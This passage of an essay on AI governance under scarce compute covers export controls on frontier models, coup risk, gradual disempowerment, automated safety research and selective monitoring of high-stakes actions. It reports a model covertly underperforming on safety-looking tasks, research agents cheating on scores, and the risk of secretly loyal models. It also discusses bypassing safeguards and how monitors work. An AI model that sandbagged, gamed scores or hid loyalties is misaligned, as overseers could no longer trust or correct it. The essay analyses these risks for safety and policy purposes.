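Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

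The government worried that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

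US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign members were still waiting for Mythos 5 then.

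The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The limit probably didn't last long, since The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per task with Fable 5's in July.

Google itself chose to restrict who could use Gemini 4 Carbon at first. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reports that on 28 October the company gave the model to some members of its Fairwind Program while it tested the safeguards. The programme has about 650 partners, including Accenture and CrowdStrike, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google checks applicants' backgrounds and forbids them to share or resell access (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). On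 10 November, Google announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Using it in the Gemini app requires a $100-a-month subscription, though Google is giving 10,000 scientists free access for six months.

| Model | Who could use it during the restriction | General access | Length of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
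| Claude Mythos Preview | Over 50 organisations at first | 9 June, through Fable 5 | 63 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody (over 100 US organisations had Mythos 5 for the last five days) | 1 July | 19 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected security teams | 10 November | 13 days |

Leicht was right about who would get access first, but the public waited only weeks. At the recent growth rate of time horizons, a 63-day lead lets a company give an AI tasks about one and a half times as long, which is useful but hardly enough to dominate a rival. The lasting restrictions on access apply mainly to versions without safeguards. Frontier prices also haven't risen as he forecast. Google launched Carbon at Argon's introductory price, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is listed at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1.

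The export order lasted only 19 days, but it may matter more than that suggests, because a government that can shut down a model has power over its developer even if it owns none of the chips. The government made a leading model unavailable worldwide within hours, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the problem. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made the threat of another shutdown costly.

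### Exclusive access and human cooperation

Controlling the best AI doesn't automatically mean controlling a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, all of whom can refuse. It argues that AI more capable than top human experts could remove this check, because a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. It treats exclusive access as a separate danger, because a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a coup or hack and take over the army's robots.

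Exclusive access to AI experts is dangerous even when there are few copies. A thousand expensive AI experts need at most about 20,000 H100s, less than 2% of what OpenAI had in October 2025. A chief executive might divert that many chips without most of the staff noticing. Keeping a thousand human weapons designers and hackers quiet would be much harder, since any one of them could warn the authorities. Scarcity makes this danger worse, because the government, the press and rival companies would have few AI experts of their own to uncover or resist the executive's plan.

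Replacing human cooperation takes far more copies. The chips that OpenAI used to run models in 2025 could support at most 240,000 expensive workers, about a tenth of the number of people in the US armed forces. If inference were a hundred times cheaper, the same chips could support as many workers as there are people in the armed forces, or far more. But a ruler would still need machines to replace the soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Cheaper inference wouldn't provide those machines, so officials would probably lose their power to refuse to cooperate before soldiers did.

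How long scarcity protects people depends on when expert-level AI arrives. Forethought estimates that a leading AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, assuming each is as efficient as a human brain. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, the project could still run 10 to 100 million, enough to replace the office staff of almost any government. Rulers would depend on people for longer if an expert-level model arrived in 2027 than if the same model arrived in 2030.

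Taking power also requires fewer people than keeping it. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening. A small group might manage this with a few thousand AI-controlled weapons. But if the country then went on strike, 10,000 AI experts could not run its hospitals, power stations and tax offices. With many millions of cheap AI workers and enough robots, the new rulers could ignore the strike. The scarcity of AI workers therefore protects more against a lasting dictatorship than against the coup that begins one. Still, the rulers could rely on human supporters for a year or two and replace them once AI workers became plentiful.

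Forethought's other concern is secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI company might train a model to serve one person while appearing to obey the law, and that model could then help build successors with the same hidden aim. A whole workforce can be copied from one compromised model, so the number of copies makes little difference to whether this happens. If there are few copies, auditors have more time before the model spreads through government, but restricted access means fewer outsiders can examine it.

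Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to the strongest models. This doesn't require a public release, so a dangerous model can still be kept away from criminals. But the groups have to be independent of anyone who might seize power, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to try. A user list that needs government approval, like the one for Mythos 5 in June, is therefore poor protection against a coup by a head of state.

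An AI company can refuse to cooperate too. Bove reports that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Department of Defense then designated it a "supply-chain risk". A government would have to negotiate with such a company if it had no other possible supplier, but could otherwise go to a more willing one. Forethought still wants armed forces to buy AI from more than one provider, so that nobody can corrupt all of it at once. Because both considerations are sound, Forethought also wants rules that apply to every supplier.

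### Losing power gradually

People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. People spend what they earn from work, so companies make what people want to buy. Governments rely largely on taxes from that work, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and reasonably content.

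If AI does most of the work, these incentives weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use those profits to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow further. Anyone who resists is at a disadvantage. For example, a firm that insists on human supervision will be slower than its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain well off while losing their influence, or might become unable to afford land and energy because AI systems outbid them. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that seeks power.

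*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, notes that such accounts assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose control. Leicht gives other reasons for doubt, at least about the United States. Voters there can still tax or even shut down AI companies, and economists disagree about whether AI will replace workers or just move them to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters lose their influence once a government no longer needs them.

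Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. Many of them get their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work, and give their citizens little say. Norway has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found oil. If the comparison holds, the institutions a country has when AI becomes plentiful will strongly affect how much say its citizens have afterward.

Scarcity would give countries more time to prepare those institutions. All the world's AI chips together could run 1 to 10 million of the expensive workers. If that number grew tenfold every year, it would match the human workforce in two and a half to three and a half years. If AI workers were a hundred times cheaper, it would take six to eighteen months. Scarcity would therefore add about two years, during which people would keep their bargaining power because employers and governments would still depend on them.

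People could lose influence over decisions sooner. Advising leaders is one of the valuable jobs that scarce AI workers would do first. Giving each of the world's 2,000 largest companies and 200 governments ten AI advisers would take only 22,000 AI workers. If leaders came to follow that advice without question, AI would shape many of the most important decisions while nearly everyone still had a job.

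Scarcity may not delay the effect on education and training either. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. Students make that choice years in advance, so a single expensive AI surgeon or lawyer could deter them from training. If AI then stayed scarce longer than they expected, too few people would have become experts, and the owners of the AI could charge even more.

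### What outsiders know about internal models

Voters and lawmakers mostly judge AI by the models they can use. Developers also have unreleased models, as METR found at Anthropic, and may reserve the best ones for research when chips are scarce. If the length of the tasks AI can do keeps growing at the recent rate, a model six months ahead of the public ones can do tasks about three times as long. A parliament might debate an AI that can do a day's work while the developer already uses one that can do three days' work.

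Inference scaling can hide what a model can do, even when the public has access to the same model. A customer who spends a dollar on a question doesn't see what the model could do with $10,000, but the developer can find out. Forethought recommends that developers share information about how they use their compute as well as what their models can do. This information would reveal whether a company was using a large part of its chips to run AI workers for itself.

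Current rules only partly cover developers' internal use of their models. Leicht describes a US executive order that gives the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. Anthropic has promised to let government partners test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security before it releases them broadly. Both arrangements inform the executive branch rather than Congress or the public. Both are also tied to a release, so a developer could keep a model to itself for a year before either applied.

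The EU AI Act is less clear. One of its recitals, which help to interpret the law, exempts models that a company uses purely internally, but under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the law exempts the summaries from public records requests, and developers have to publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others. Emergency officials may therefore learn about a risk that voters and most legislators never hear of. The law also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass injury or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction, serious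 crimes by unsupervised AI, or a model that escapes control. A chief executive's use of a model to plan a bloodless coup could fall outside that definition.

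## Dividing scarce AI labour between safety and other work

Scarcity may give safety researchers time to study a powerful system before many copies exist, but it also makes AI help with that research expensive.

### Time to study the first expert-level systems

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord sees reason for hope if human-level systems cost more than human workers. Such systems wouldn't earn enough to fund their wider use, so they would exist for a while without transforming society. During that time, safety researchers could examine them and world leaders could see what they do.

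Demonstrating a system to leaders takes very little AI labour. Even at $1,000 per expert hour, a 40-hour demonstration costs only $40,000. Studying a system properly takes far more labour and helps only if the developer waits for the results. The developer may not wait, since an AI too expensive for ordinary customers can still be worth using for the developer's own research.

Outsiders also need access to the system. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which shows that a company may grant this access, but also that such work is slow. At the recent growth rate of time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can do grows by a factor of about 1.6 in that time.

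Finally, the findings have to apply to later models. They probably will if scarcity ends because cheaper chips let more people run the same weights, but they may not if the developer trains a new model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, got less done when a task looked like safety research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the previous generation's GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such difference, so researchers who studied only the older model would have missed the problem.

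### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 for using AI labour to make AI safer, which he calls "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI workers help build more capable AI, which is then better at building the next system. In the safety loop, AI workers help people make AI systems safe, assess their dangers and hold back development where necessary, so that people can safely use more capable AI to help them further. Carlsmith mainly fears that the capability loop will run on fast AI labour while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labour.

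The safety loop works best while AI is capable enough to be useful but can't yet disempower people. Carlsmith calls this range the "sweet spot". A shortage of chips probably extends the range, because a few thousand copies with ordinary human skills can't overpower humanity by sheer numbers. But the shortage also reduces how much work people can get out of AI within it.

Carlsmith's case for automating safety research assumes that AI researchers will be faster than people and easier to multiply. When each copy needs many chips, they may still be faster, but there will be few of them. He also warns that a developer could have AI capable of excellent safety research but not give that research enough computing power, money, staff or time. He considers this danger extremely serious and says he has no clever solution.

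### What an hour of safety work costs

At recent chip rents, an hour of expensive AI expert work costs $40 to $390. A thousand AI safety workers, each working a human's 2,000 hours a year, would cost $80 million to $780 million a year. A thousand people working the same hours at $150 an hour would cost $300 million. If inference were a hundred times cheaper, the AI workers would cost $0.8 million to $7.8 million.

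The rent understates what a developer gives up by using an AI worker for safety. If the worker could instead bring in $1,000 an hour from a customer, or save a costly training run, the developer loses that income or saving. Scarcity raises this cost because the few available workers go to the most valuable jobs first. A university or charity that wants to use AI workers to study AI safety has to compete with the buyers who need them for those jobs, and at the higher prices it would often do better to hire people.

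### Ten thousand workers or a million

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety research, a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows how many AI workers would join them. The figures in brackets compare the combined safety workforce of people and AIs with the people alone.

| Share of AI workers assigned to safety | 10,000 AI workers in total | 1,000,000 AI workers in total |
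|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 (1.1 times) | 10,000 (11 times) |
| 10% | 1,000 (2 times) | 100,000 (101 times) |
| 30% | 3,000 (4 times) | 300,000 (301 times) |

A careless company with a million AI workers could do more safety research than a careful company with ten thousand. If the careless company assigned 1% of its workers to safety, it would have 10,000 safety workers, while the careful company would have only 3,000 even if it assigned 30%.

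But capability research would grow too. Suppose 5,000 people work on it, and half of all AI workers join them. With 10,000 AI workers in total, the capability workforce doubles. With a million AI workers, it becomes 101 times as large, while assigning 1% of them to safety makes the safety workforce only 11 times as large.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to these increases in staff, because experiments also need chips. The next table uses the earlier formula with equal weights for labour and compute, an elasticity of two thirds and no additional chips for experiments.

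| | 10,000 AI workers, 30% on safety | 1,000,000 AI workers, 1% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 1.4 times as fast | 3.3 times as fast |
| Safety research, if it needs compute as much as capability research does | 1.8 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast |
| Safety research, if only labour limits it | 4 times as fast | 11 times as fast |

If safety research needs compute as much as capability research does, it speeds up more than capability research in the company with few AI workers and less in the company with many. If labour is its only limit, safety research speeds up about three times as much as capability research in both companies. The 30% share for safety is also probably too high for the company with few workers, because a company is unlikely to give safety that many of its AI workers when each is most valuable elsewhere.

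The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that companies commit a fixed share of their compute to automated safety research. It also suggests that they use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve AI. A month of work by every copy of the model is about 8% of a year's work, but it would be done before the model does capability research. Project Glasswing gave defenders a similar head start. However, the company would lose a month of revenue and progress, and some experiments take longer than a month.

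Delaying the next, more dangerous model at the end of the scarcity period might help even more than raising safety's share of AI labour early on. If the number of AI workers starts at 10,000 and grows tenfold a year, it reaches a million after two years, and about 44% of the AI labour in those two years comes in the last three months. Raising the safety share from 10% to 20% throughout the first year adds about 3,900 worker-years of safety work. A one-month delay at the end adds over 8,000, even with the share at 10%. This supports Carlsmith's view that extra time remains very valuable even after AI can do safety research.

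### Whether safety research is short of labour or compute

The forum post scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect how much AI could speed them up. One factor was whether labour or compute limits progress, with higher scores meaning that labour is the limit. Safety areas averaged 8.1 on this factor and capability areas 4.5, so in this respect additional AI workers should help safety research more.

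The other factors mostly favoured capability research. Safety areas averaged 3.4 and capability areas 7.5 on how easily researchers can tell whether their work has succeeded. The weighted totals were 5.2 for safety and 6.4 for capability, and the author predicted that most capability research would become ten times as fast before safety research did. Without the compute factor, the gap would be wider, at about 4.0 for safety and 7.3 for capability. These scores are rough judgments that the author made in about a week and averaged with ratings from three AI models.

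Some safety research needs a lot of compute. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, partly by looking for "features", patterns that correspond to particular concepts. Anthropic's researchers thought that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than it took to train the model. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pre-training produced models that secretly scheme against people, researchers might have to test other ways of pre-training, which could quickly become expensive. Studying a model that is expensive to run also adds to the cost of research, because researchers need copies of it as test subjects as well as assistants.

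One reader of the forum post argued that improvements in AI capabilities will take longer to test. Once AI can do most week-long jobs, checking whether a new model is better may take a week, while many safety experiments can still use tasks that last minutes or hours. That may be true, but some dangerous behaviour might appear only when an agent works for days.

### Which safety research AI can do

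Carlsmith expects research whose results can be scored numerically to be the easiest to automate, followed by ordinary experimental science. He worries most about conceptual research, such as working out how a future AI might become dangerous, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives examples of safety tasks with a score, such as making models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick them into breaking their rules). People would still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

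In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on tasks of this kind. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and saw its score. The agents shared their results and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

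The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

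The agents cost about $4 an hour each and the people $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost $128, while getting ideas from people cost up to $5,100 per behaviour. If the agents had been a hundred times as expensive, they would have cost $12,800, and asking people would have been cheaper. Renting the chip for each training attempt cost about $3 at recent prices, so labour was the larger expense for this kind of safety research.

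Adding more copies of an AI may not help as much as adding more people. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. This didn't seem to hurt the scores, but thousands of copies might spend much of their time on nearly identical ideas.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result covers only the ten behaviours, but it suggests that a cheaper, weaker model could do some of the safety work on an expensive new one, leaving the new model's scarce copies for research that needs them.

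Chen and colleagues warn that their approach may be much slower for failures that appear only after days of work, because each attempt would need many long runs. Their agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

### Choosing and checking the research

AI is much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score 135 AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one to the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did little better than chance or worse. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored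 near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The models' choices changed with the order of the proposals, and the models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question. A reader of *TASTE* asked whether the comparison was fair, because the researchers could discuss and revise their scores and the models apparently could not. The human standard is also unreliable, since researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time across the wider set of proposals before any discussion.

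Baig and colleagues found that one model, Fable 5, improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Good judgment may therefore be one of the abilities that are expensive at first.

Poor choices waste more when labour is scarce. Suppose a developer has 1,000 AI safety workers and must choose between many pairs of proposals, each with one good idea and one useless one. If it chooses correctly 60% of the time, about 600 workers do something useful. Adding 20% more AI workers would raise that to 720, while having people make the choices would raise it to 770 if they were right 77% of the time.

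AI workers may also do safety research badly without telling anyone. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like capability research. IT之家 reports that the model completed 10% of the scored items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. If this gap held for all research, 1,000 AI safety workers would get as much done as 625 capability workers.

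OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage and thinks GPT-6 Astra was probably too cautious about tasks that looked risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, considers the result alarming anyway, because a model that quietly did poor safety work could leave its successors with the same flaws. One OpenAI researcher's project stalled for days until they switched to another model, but a developer with the only expert-level model would have nothing equally capable to switch to.

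Even a well-meaning AI could mislead its developer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, which would leave the developer wrongly confident that its next model was safe. When AI workers are scarce, people have more time to check each one's output, so such errors are somewhat easier to catch.

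### Paying for extra safety only where catastrophe is possible

Besides doing research, AI workers can help prevent disasters by checking what other copies are about to do. The usual objection to expensive checks is that a company that pays for them will lose customers to one that doesn't. This is much less of a problem if the company pays for them only when an action could cause a catastrophe. The extra cost is:

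extra cost = share of actions × (cost multiple − 1)

If a company spends 100 times as much as usual on 0.1% of its AI workers' actions, its total bill rises by 9.9%. The extra money could pay for several models to examine an important action independently, or for a slower model that people have tested more thoroughly. If the company had 10,000 AI workers, the extra work would take up about 900 of them.

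The company has to identify the dangerous actions before they happen. Some are fairly obvious, such as changing how the next model is trained. It can also arrange its work so that dangerous actions go through a few controlled channels, as many firms do with bank transfers. But an action that looks routine may matter a great deal.

False alarms are expensive too. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the dangerous actions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Because harmless actions are so much more common, the filter flags about 1.1% of all actions, and the total cost more than doubles. A tenth of the dangerous actions still get no extra protection. To keep the extra cost near 10%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless actions.

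Scarcity makes it harder to spend extra on dangerous actions by the most capable AI, since its few copies will do the most important jobs. If 5% of their actions could cause a catastrophe, spending 100 times the normal amount on each of those would make the total bill about six times as large. A company willing to pay only 10% more in total could spend three times the normal amount on each dangerous action.
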